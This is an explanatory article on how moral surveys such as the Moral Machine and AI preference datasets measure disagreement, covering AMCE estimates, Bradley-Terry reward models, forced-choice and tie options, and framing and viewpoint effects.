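# Measured moral disagreement about AI behavior: real differences and artifacts of measurement

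## What moral surveys and preference datasets measure

Measured moral disagreement about AI is the spread of answers researchers record when they ask people how AI systems should behave. Most of these answers come from moral surveys and preference datasets. In a moral survey, researchers ask a large number of people, often online and in many countries at once, what a machine ought to do in hypothetical dilemmas. A preference dataset records how people, called annotators, chose among or rated AI responses, and developers use it to train or evaluate AI systems. Preference datasets influence AI systems directly through training, while surveys do so indirectly through regulators, manufacturers and public argument.

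Each survey or dataset yields three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the average answer, such as the share of a country's respondents who want a self-driving car to spare a child rather than an adult. The second is disagreement between individuals, which is how often two randomly chosen respondents from that country would answer differently. The third is the group gap, which is the difference between the average answers of two groups, such as two countries. A flawed question can distort the average without changing the gap, or the reverse, so a valid criticism of one quantity may not apply to another.

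### The Moral Machine

The best-known moral survey about machines is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made there by December 2017.

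Every screen in the Moral Machine shows a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed and two pictures of what could happen next. In the example that Awad and colleagues print, the car either stays on course and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal, or swerves and kills its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. A button opens a written description of the victims, but visitors who don't open it answer from the icons alone. The characters are certain to be what they appear to be, and the ones the visitor does not spare are certain to die. The researchers conceded that this certainty was technologically unrealistic but kept it to make the project tractable.

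The screen presents a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the listed options and cannot declare a tie, refuse or propose an alternative. Critics have objected that respondents therefore cannot express the view that a car should treat all potential victims equally.

Dilemmas come in sessions of 13. Twelve of them cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and higher against lower social status. In each of these twelve, the software also randomly sets which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is riding in the car or walking, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, for a total of nine factors. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. Each side has one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that includes a baby in a stroller,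 a doctor, a criminal and a dog. This gives roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones.

In an age dilemma, each character on one side is matched with an older character of the same sex on the other, such as a girl with a woman or a man with an elderly man. This keeps preferences about sex from being mistaken for preferences about age.

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives, and sparing the young. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They had only a slight preference for letting the car stay on course. About 490,000 visitors filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves, and their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices in the dilemmas. None of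 these six traits divided visitors into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, men and women both favored sparing women, though women favored it more.

Awad and colleagues thought the differences between countries posed a bigger problem for policy. They grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their scores on the nine factors and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also stood out for a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing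 women and the fit.

The researchers checked these patterns against the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values. Countries that differ more from the United States in that survey also tend to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Pure noise would not produce this correlation, but a distortion that varies with culture could. Translated wording, or differences between countries in who uses the internet, might cause such a distortion.

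### Conjoint analysis and the AMCE

Each visitor sees a tiny fraction of the possible dilemmas, and the options in each dilemma differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that randomly varies many features of two options and infers from people's choices how much each feature affects them. Marketing researchers developed it in the early 1970s to study what consumers want.

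The version used here comes from political science. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) addresses a weakness of ordinary survey experiments. If one group of respondents reads about a Mexican immigrant and another about a Russian one, the name, face and country of origin all change together, and respondents may also infer a different education or religion. Researchers can't tell which of these differences affected the answers. Randomizing the features independently keeps them from changing together.

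Their summary measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the change in the probability that an option is chosen when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. A paper from October 2026, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, still defines it in these terms. For age in the Moral Machine the calculation runs as follows. Fix every other detail of a dilemma, for example that the group is on foot, crossing legally and directly in the car's path. Take the probability that visitors spare the group when its members are young, subtract the probability that they spare it when its members are older, and note the difference. Repeat this for every other combination of details, then average the differences:

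AMCE of youth = average over x of [ P(spared | young, x) − P(spared | older, x) ]

Here x stands for all the other details. No visitor judges the same dilemma in both versions, but the software assigns the details at random, so analysts can compare the dilemmas that had young characters with those that had older ones. This comparison also assumes that a visitor's answer does not depend on earlier dilemmas or on which picture is on the left. Awad and colleagues tested both assumptions and reported stable estimates.

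The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and older groups, not the share of visitors who preferred the young. An age dilemma always sets a younger group against an older one, and only one can survive, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They are therefore about 0.745 and 0.255, which means visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four age dilemmas.

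The figure depends on how the dilemmas pair characters as well as on visitors' values. Suppose that half the dilemmas had set young people against young people, or old against old. In those, a given group would survive half the time whatever anyone thought about age. The overall survival rates for young and old would then be about 62 and 38 percent, and the AMCE would fall to about 0.245, with no change in anyone's values. Awad and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that adding such pairs in equal proportion would halve the effects for age, sex, fitness, status and species.

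An AMCE also can't distinguish disagreement between people from variation in how each person decides across dilemmas. If three-quarters of decisions spare the young, it doesn't follow that three-quarters of people favor the young. In one country, three-quarters of people might always spare the young while the rest always spare the old. In another, everyone might spare the young in most dilemmas but make an exception when, say, the young people are jaywalking. Both countries could have an AMCE of 0.49, even though people hold opposed principles in the first and share the same principle in the second.

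### From one comparison to a reward model

Preference datasets rarely contain dilemmas as stark as a runaway car. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how values enter ordinary conversations with a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The reply could be religious, with a wish that the user's faith will bring them strength, or secular, with a reminder that healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

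An annotator who reads both replies and prefers the spiritual one can record that preference in different ways, depending on the interface. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the annotator to favor one reply. For training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a pair, with one reply labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and discard how strong the preference was. The labels are relative, so a chosen reply may be poor if the annotator thought the other was worse.

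Some researchers collect ratings instead of comparisons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a dataset built to capture disagreement across cultures. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models on topics of their own choosing. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. Ratings record how strongly someone feels, which a choice between replies does not, but Kirk and colleagues accepted that ratings are also noisier and harder to compare between people.

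The chosen and rejected replies then go into the training of a reward model. This is an AI model, typically a language model with a modified output, that takes a message and a reply and returns one number, the reply's score. The link between scores and human choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. In words, the probability that a judge picks reply A over reply B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores mean even odds, and the larger the lead, the closer the probability comes to certainty. In symbols, with s(A) and s(B) for the scores and exp for the exponential function:

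P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [ exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))) ]

If the spiritual reply has a score of 1 and the secular reply a score of 0, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that an annotator picks the spiritual one. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same 73 percent. The reward model's training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Here that penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the spiritual reply and 1.31 if the annotator chose the secular one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, while keeping it close to its earlier behavior. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, Lambert treats the Bradley-Terry model as a useful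 approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the two replies, and 60 choose the spiritual one and 40 the secular one. The best-fitting scores differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The difference would be the same if the split came from 100 undecided annotators who each had a 60 percent chance of choosing the spiritual reply. The scores therefore can't be used to tell a firm division between believers and non-believers from a mild inclination that everyone shares. In both cases, training pushes the chatbot toward the spiritual reply for every user.

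Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed this merging in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean information that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that averages the probability that a reply beats each of the others. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. An AMCE is similar because it also depends on how often something wins, averaged over the alternatives it was compared with.

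Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a single preference score must cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and any influence from the interface, so it measures more than values. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much this matters for current commercial systems, because developers rarely publish their human preference data with the methods behind it and increasingly mix in feedback from AI models in undisclosed proportions. Evidence from public datasets such as PRISM therefore applies to those systems only by inference.

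### What would make an answer real

Moral surveys and preference datasets record answers, which may or may not reflect people's values. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most explicit scheme for telling which answers do. It observes that RLHF assumes that people have preferences about AI responses, that the annotation task captures those preferences, and that combining many annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Researchers who study disagreement have mostly questioned the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two and sort answers into four types.

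A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds because the task requires it, so it carries no information about values. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information, since the person does care about those considerations, but different wording or a different day might bring up others. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, as when an annotator misunderstands the task or does not read the reply. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may be only loosely formed. Ghafouri and colleagues see these four types as regions of a continuum. They recommend dropping or discounting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, repairing the instrument where there are artifacts, and keeping genuine preferences, including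 those that conflict.

Survey research provides four tests of a genuine preference. A person's answer should stay the same over time, stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, predict what the person does, and fit the person's related attitudes. For example, someone who puts great weight on a value in one question should not ignore it in the next.

These tests are hard to run with either instrument. A Moral Machine visitor will almost never see the same dilemma twice, so the site's ordinary data cannot show whether answers are stable. Checking those answers against behavior is nearly impossible, because hardly anyone will ever decide whom a car should hit. Judgments of chatbot replies are easier to check against behavior, since people go on to use one system or abandon another, but most preference datasets do not ask the same annotator to judge the same reply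 again. Ghafouri and colleagues found repeated or near-identical items in two public datasets, and many annotators contradicted themselves on them.

Someone who chooses reply A in 75 percent of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A, and statisticians have models for such preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. They reject it for non-attitudes, where the person has no preference to measure, and for variation that follows surface features such as the order of the replies. An average across contexts can also be stable but misleading if the contexts in the survey don't resemble the ones in which the AI system will act.

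The tests also cannot show whether a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose annotators in one country understand "helpful" as "informative" while annotators in another understand it as "emotionally supportive". All of them may answer consistently and report preferences they really hold, yet the two groups have answered different questions. Repeating the question to the same people will not reveal this problem.

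### The measured gap

Real preferences can thus produce a spurious gap between groups. The reverse is possible as well, because a comparison of two large groups can be sound even if many of the individual answers are poor. A piece of arithmetic governs both cases. Let the bias in a group be the amount by which its measured average differs from its true one. Each group's measured average is then its true average plus its bias, and subtracting group B from group A gives:

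measured gap = true gap + (bias in group A − bias in group B)

A bias that both groups share shifts their average answers by the same amount, so it does not change the gap between them. The invented numbers below show the percentage of each group who would have a car spare the younger person, where the true figures are always 60 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B.

| Invented case | Measured in A | Measured in B | True gap | Measured gap |
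|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of +12 points in both groups | 72% | 62% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Bias of +12 in A and +4 in B | 72% | 54% | 10 points | 18 points |
| Bias of +4 in A and +14 in B | 64% | 64% | 10 points | 0 points |

In the top row, the survey question inflates support for the young by the same amount in both groups, so the averages are too high but the difference between them is accurate. Evidence that the question inflates support would therefore discredit the averages but not the difference. Challenging the difference requires evidence that the question inflates support more in one group than in the other. This happens in the lower rows, where the measured difference is either nearly twice the real one or zero.

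Researchers can observe the true gap in moral views only in invented examples. With real data, they can ask the same question using a second method that is unlikely to share the first one's biases, and check whether the gap remains. People with no opinion may have no true answer to compare against, so for them "bias" can only mean a difference from a reference method that the researcher has more reason to trust.

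The same flaw can also bias two groups by different amounts. If the true figures are still 60 and 50 percent, but one visitor in five in each group clicks on the wrong picture by mistake, the measured figure in group A drops to 56 percent, because group A has more supporters of the young than opponents and so more of them misclick. In group B the mistakes cancel out and the figure stays at 50 percent. The bias is −4 points in group A and zero in group B, so the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

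The shared bias also changes the measured disagreement between individuals. In the top row of the table, the true chance that two random members of group A give different answers is 48 percent. The shared bias of 12 points lowers the measured chance to about 40 percent, so group A would look more united than it is, even though the survey measures its gap with group B correctly.

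## Forced choice and missing options

The Moral Machine's forced choice leaves no answer for respondents who think a car should ignore the feature that distinguishes the victims. Someone who wants self-driving cars to disregard sex must still choose between saving a man and saving a woman. If they save the woman, the software records the same answer as it would for someone who thinks women's lives are worth more. If everyone with this view chose at random, their choices would cancel out. But even a faint inclination toward women, which these respondents would never want written into a car, can tip most of their choices the same way, so that the survey shows a ranking of lives that few respondents endorse.

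### Adding an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the Moral Machine had produced such a ranking. For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people through the online panel Prolific, half in the US and half in the UK. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 participants in the US and 1,178 in the UK.

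These participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each feature in the Moral Machine except species. They saw no pictures of crashes. For 1,129 randomly chosen participants, each question had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives more figures from the study's supplement. When people had to choose between children and elderly people, 96.1 percent saved the children. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3 percent chose it and only 22.2 percent saved the children. Equal treatment was the most common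 answer to every question except the one about numbers, where 60.0 percent still wanted the car to save more people.

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the two groups should have held similar views. So at most 2.1 percent of participants wanted cars to favor either sex. If everyone else had chosen at random when given only two options, at most about 51 percent would have saved women. Most of the 87.7 percent who did must therefore have leaned toward women but would have chosen equal treatment if they could.

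Adding the third option also makes people appear less divided about gender and more divided about age. Two randomly chosen participants would disagree about gender 22 percent of the time with two options, but only 4 percent of the time with three. For age, disagreement rises from about 7 percent to 35 percent. The forced choice split people who nearly all agreed that gender should not matter, and it hid a real division over whether age should count at all.

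One of the attention checks asked participants whether equal treatment had been among their options, so Bigman and Gray dropped some people who had overlooked that option. This probably raised the share who chose equal treatment, but it can't explain the whole result. Assuming exclusions were about equally common in both versions, equal treatment would keep its majority on age even if every excluded person had rejected it.

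A more serious problem is that "treat equally" was the only option that did not mention killing, so it may have sounded as if nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Bigman and Gray replaced it with an option to decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). The majority for ignoring age shrank to 61.1 percent, and 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law rather than ignore lawfulness.

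In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used personal features, including age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. Choosing between whole policies is closer to what a regulator does, but it combines the personal features into one option. Someone who would accept a preference for children but not one for the rich would have to reject the second car, so the result is weak evidence about age alone.

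Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the results might well have shown a racial bias. That would not mean people want self-driving cars to decide whom to spare by race.

### The reply and the slider data

The Moral Machine researchers responded to this criticism in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the method of asking can affect the results but objected to the wording of the third option. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as "treat equally" but attract fewer people. They also noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions in Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less flattering wording. Wording may not account for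 all of that drop, because the second study also used a different panel and had no British participants.

They also argue that Moral Machine visitors could ignore age. Every dilemma varies at least two features, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could decide by something else, such as who was crossing legally. If most visitors had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero, but it was 0.49.

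Many Moral Machine visitors apparently used other features to decide dilemmas that involved gender. Visitors spared the women in about 56 percent of these dilemmas (an AMCE of 0.12), while 87.7 percent of participants saved women in Bigman and Gray's two-option question, where they had only gender to go by. The difference is smaller for age, with about 75 percent sparing the young in the Moral Machine and 96 percent in Bigman and Gray. The samples and formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but age seems to have mattered to many visitors even when they had other grounds for a decision.

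Awad and colleagues then presented previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor who wanted age ignored could set it to the midpoint. 585,531 people moved at least one slider. Their settings confirmed the four strong preferences from the dilemmas, which were for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For four weak preferences, including those for women and the fit, the most common setting was equal treatment. The exception was social status, where visitors had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders.

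However, the software set each slider's starting position to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the decisions that visitor had just made. Someone who had saved the child in both age dilemmas would probably have found the age slider already close to the baby, and would have had to contradict those decisions to move it to the neutral midpoint. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that a wish to stay consistent kept some people from doing so, although many did move the slider part of the way. The invitation to the page also asked visitors to help the researchers understand their decisions, so some may have described how they had chosen rather than how they thought a car should choose.

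Awad and colleagues tried to account for the starting positions by separately analyzing the people who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. This check only partly addresses the problem. Over 99 percent of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, but the number who moved any particular one ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, and two-thirds of visitors left the least-adjusted slider where it started. People who moved a slider may still have stopped near its starting position. The analysis also excludes anyone whose slider started at the midpoint and who was content to leave it there.

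The starting positions biased answers toward visitors' earlier choices. The result for status is convincing because visitors moved away from those choices despite this bias. The result for age could reflect either conviction or the starting position. Random starting positions would have distinguished between these explanations.

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. The table compares the three features for which the full set of figures is available.

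| Feature | Two options | "Treat equally" as third option | Ignoring the feature as third option | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% choose it | 17.9% choose it | Save more |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% choose it | 61.1% choose it | Save the young |
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% choose it | 92.6% choose it | Equality |

Both methods show that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender and status. A narrow majority in the second study favored sparing the law-abiding, and the slider results lean the same way. The results conflict mainly on age.

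### What "equally" means

In a forced choice, a car that treats a child and an elderly person equally must still hit one of them. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that what people want here should be called "impartiality" rather than "equality". They follow the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality rules out considering age or sex but does not determine whom to hit. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly forbids weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

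A car therefore needs a further rule, and several rules are impartial. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between victims from one accident to the next. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, staying on course always kills the woman. That is impartial because her sex plays no part, but it doesn't give the two an equal chance of surviving, as choosing at random would. Some cases need a combination of rules. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and child, and it can swerve one way to save the mother or the other way to save the child. Staying on course would kill both. An acceptable rule might be to save as many people as possible, then choose at random between the options that remain.

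Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman tested which impartial rule people prefer by giving 102 participants three dilemmas, each in three versions. The dilemmas set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. The third option was always an impartial rule: inaction, random choice or alternation. Participants chose the impartial option 68 percent of the time overall. They chose inaction most often, at 76 percent, followed by random choice at 67 percent and alternation at 61 percent. Their choices varied more with the type of victim. They chose the impartial option 90 percent of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74 percent when they differed in status, but only 41 percent when they differed in age.

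Support for ignoring age depends heavily on the wording. It was 77.3 percent when the option was to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally, 61.1 percent when it was to decide whom to kill without considering age, and 41.17 percent when it was a concrete rule such as staying on course. A majority therefore supported ignoring age under the first two wordings but not the third. The 2025 study is small, with a margin of error of up to about ten points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points from the second wording. The three studies also recruited different people, so the wording may not explain the whole decline.

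Under all three wordings, almost nobody wanted to save the elderly person at the child's expense. The wording affects how many people think age should count, but those who do almost all favor the child. This looks more like a constructed preference than a non-attitude. Respondents seem to believe both that children have more life ahead of them and that a car should not discriminate, and the wording influences which view prevails. Awad and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the two methods may bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences".

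### Leaving it to chance

Random choice has attracted more research than the other impartial rules. *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (De Freitas and Cikara, 2021) found that people were more morally outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even a group they did not favor, than by cars that killed at random. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman reply that people liked randomness for its impartiality, and that no other impartial option was available. They found that inaction was more popular than random choice, which supports their reply.

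Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested whether people would leave a decision to chance even when they could choose to harm fewer people. In a German laboratory, participants earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose whether one other person or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer draw lots. The draw was chosen by 46 percent of deciders when real money was at stake, compared with 34.6 percent when it was not. The difference may be due to chance, since each condition had only about 50 deciders.

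A draw might appeal to people merely because it spares them a decision. To check this, the researchers asked 72 other students to rate the morality of each choice, and half of them gave the highest rating to the person who drew lots. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, points to a similar split between what people prefer and what they find right. It reports that slightly more respondents preferred decisions by ethical rules, yet they saw randomization as the most just.

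Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked Americans about a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 respondents, 67.6 percent would have it kill the one, and 30.6 percent would have it choose at random. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair doubt that people would still want equal treatment if they understood it to mean randomization, because a random car would kill the larger group half the time, but nearly a third of these respondents chose randomization. Random choice was more popular when the number of people on each side was equal. In a hospital case, an algorithm could send a specialist either to a 50-year-old with a 75 percent chance of survival or to a 59-year-old with an 85 percent chance, and 51.1 percent of 372 respondents wanted a random draw.

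### Averages and gaps between countries

The evidence on the effect of offering a third option comes mostly from a few Western countries. Bigman and Gray sampled only the US and the UK, and their main results combine the two. Those results show that a third option changes the average answer, but not whether it removes the differences between countries in the Moral Machine data. If the missing option distorted answers by the same amount everywhere, those differences would remain. The slider results don't show whether it removes them either, because Awad and colleagues published them only for all users together.

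Leaving out an option could create a gap between groups or hide one. If people in two countries agree that cars should ignore age but lean different ways when they have to choose, a forced choice shows a gap even though they want the same policy. Conversely, two countries where 96 percent of people save the child under forced choice might differ widely in how many people want age ignored. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to ask the same question in many countries, with "ignore age" as a third option.

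### Ties and "neither" in AI feedback

Annotators who compare AI responses often face the same restriction. Their guidelines usually rule out ties explicitly, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Where people may declare a tie, they often do. *TODO* (2024) reports ties in 29.4 percent of one large set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous AI models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculated the rate separately for each pair of models and found a median of 11.4 percent. For closely matched pairs the median was 21.1 percent, as one would expect if users declare ties when they see little difference.

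The result of training depends heavily on how these undecided annotators are treated. In the earlier example of the user struggling with a loss, suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 prefer the spiritual reply, 20 prefer the secular one and 40 find them equally good. The table shows the score difference a reward model would learn from these same 100 people, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Treatment of the 40 undecided annotators | Spiritual : secular | Score difference |
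|---|---|---|
| They may declare a tie, and the developer drops ties | 40 : 20 | +0.69 |
| They must choose and do so at random | 60 : 40 | +0.41 |
| They must choose and all pick the longer reply, which is the spiritual one | 80 : 20 | +1.39 |
| They must choose and all pick the longer reply, which is the secular one | 40 : 60 | −0.41 |

In the last row, the reward model learns to favor the secular reply, even though twice as many annotators with an opinion preferred the spiritual one. Real annotators would not all break ties by length, but any shared habit for breaking ties has a similar effect, because the reward model's training data doesn't distinguish choices made out of habit from choices made out of conviction.

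Adding a neutral option can reduce the preferences that AI models appear to have. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reexamined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that language models value lives in some countries more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues had made the models choose between saving some number of people in one country and some number in another. When the models answered on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, they rated the countries much more evenly. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the ranking of countries returned. Bigman and Gray found a very similar effect in people.

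The other experiment shows a drawback of offering a neutral option. *GenArena* (2026) used an AI model to judge pairs of generated images that people had already compared. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, the AI judge declared a tie nearly 40 percent of the time when it had that option, and it agreed with people only 54.9 percent of the time. Without the option, agreement rose to 83.9 percent. This comparison favors forced choice because it leaves out the pairs that people had called ties, which a judge that must pick a winner always gets wrong. Still, a judge can use a tie to avoid a difficult comparison, and tired human annotators may do the same.

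A tie option can also hide weak preferences. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who answered "no preference" whenever the difference between two items was small, and counted each such answer as half a vote for each item. The estimates became more precise, but they understated the real differences. This is a loss in a study of image quality, where researchers want to measure barely noticeable differences, but not in a question about whose life to save, where a faint inclination that the respondent would not want a car to follow is better left out.

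A "tie" answer is ambiguous. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses a person who must give a kidney either to a patient who would live 10 more years and has one dependent, or to a patient who would live 20 more years and has none. Someone who can't decide may think the two claims are equally strong, or may feel torn between principles that favor different patients. If a survey forces a choice, that person's answer counts as much as a firm judgment. A single "tie" button avoids that error but doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

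Some researchers now give annotators more ways to answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lets raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, so someone who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can record both. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators one label for each of the two responses, one for a tie, and one for "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label keeps a bad response from being counted as preferred because the other was worse, but it does not distinguish an annotator who rejects both responses from one who cannot judge.

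## Wording, viewpoint and response scales

Support for ignoring age fell as the impartial option became more concrete, probably at least in part because of a framing effect. A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same choice in different words or from a different viewpoint. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, divide answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents work out what the question means, search their memory, combine what they find into an answer, and fit that answer to the available options. On matters of opinion, respondents often have no finished answer in memory, so they give what Ghafouri and colleagues call a constructed preference. This preference can be influenced by the wording, the options, the look of the screen and the earlier questions.

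### Preference reversals

Changing the type of answer can matter as much as changing the words. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with bets in 1971. Suppose, for example, that bet A pays $4 with a probability of 99 percent and bet B pays $16 with a probability of 25 percent. Their average values are almost the same, $3.96 and $4.00. Someone choosing one bet to play looks mainly at the chance of winning and takes A. When the same person names the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they start from the prize because the answer is in dollars. They then lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough for B. They ask $6 for B and only $3.80 for A, the bet they chose to play.

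This person chose A over B but put a higher price on B, which psychologists call a preference reversal. No single score for each bet can explain both answers, since A would need the higher score to explain the choice, but B would need it to explain the prices.

A reward model has to give every AI response such a score. Developers usually train it on direct comparisons, but Lambert describes datasets that start from ratings, where the developer labels the highest-rated response "chosen" and pairs it with a randomly selected lower-rated one. If an annotator would pick response A in a direct comparison but rates response B higher, the two methods turn the same person's views into opposite training examples. Such reversals would change a gap between two groups only if they were more common in one group or ran in a different direction there.

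### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Studies of self-driving cars have mostly varied the respondent's viewpoint. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used drawings adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, 807 Americans decided whether a car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. Each was randomly assigned to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to answer. In the seventh, 128 participants in a Danish laboratory each made 84 decisions about groups of up to four people, 28 from each viewpoint. The table shows how often participants would have the car kill the pedestrians.

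| Viewpoint | US, 5 seconds | US, 30 seconds | Denmark, 5 seconds | Denmark, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 57.9% |

Frank and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who would kill the pedestrian divided by the number who would not. In the American study, the odds were 1.64 times as high from the passenger's viewpoint as from the pedestrian's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.65. Most people in every condition would have killed the passenger, so the viewpoint changed only the size of that majority.

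In Denmark the odds ratio was 2.87, and the majority changed sides depending on the viewpoint. Those participants took all three viewpoints, so they may have noticed the contrast and exaggerated it. The analysis also appears to treat their 10,752 decisions as coming from different people, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

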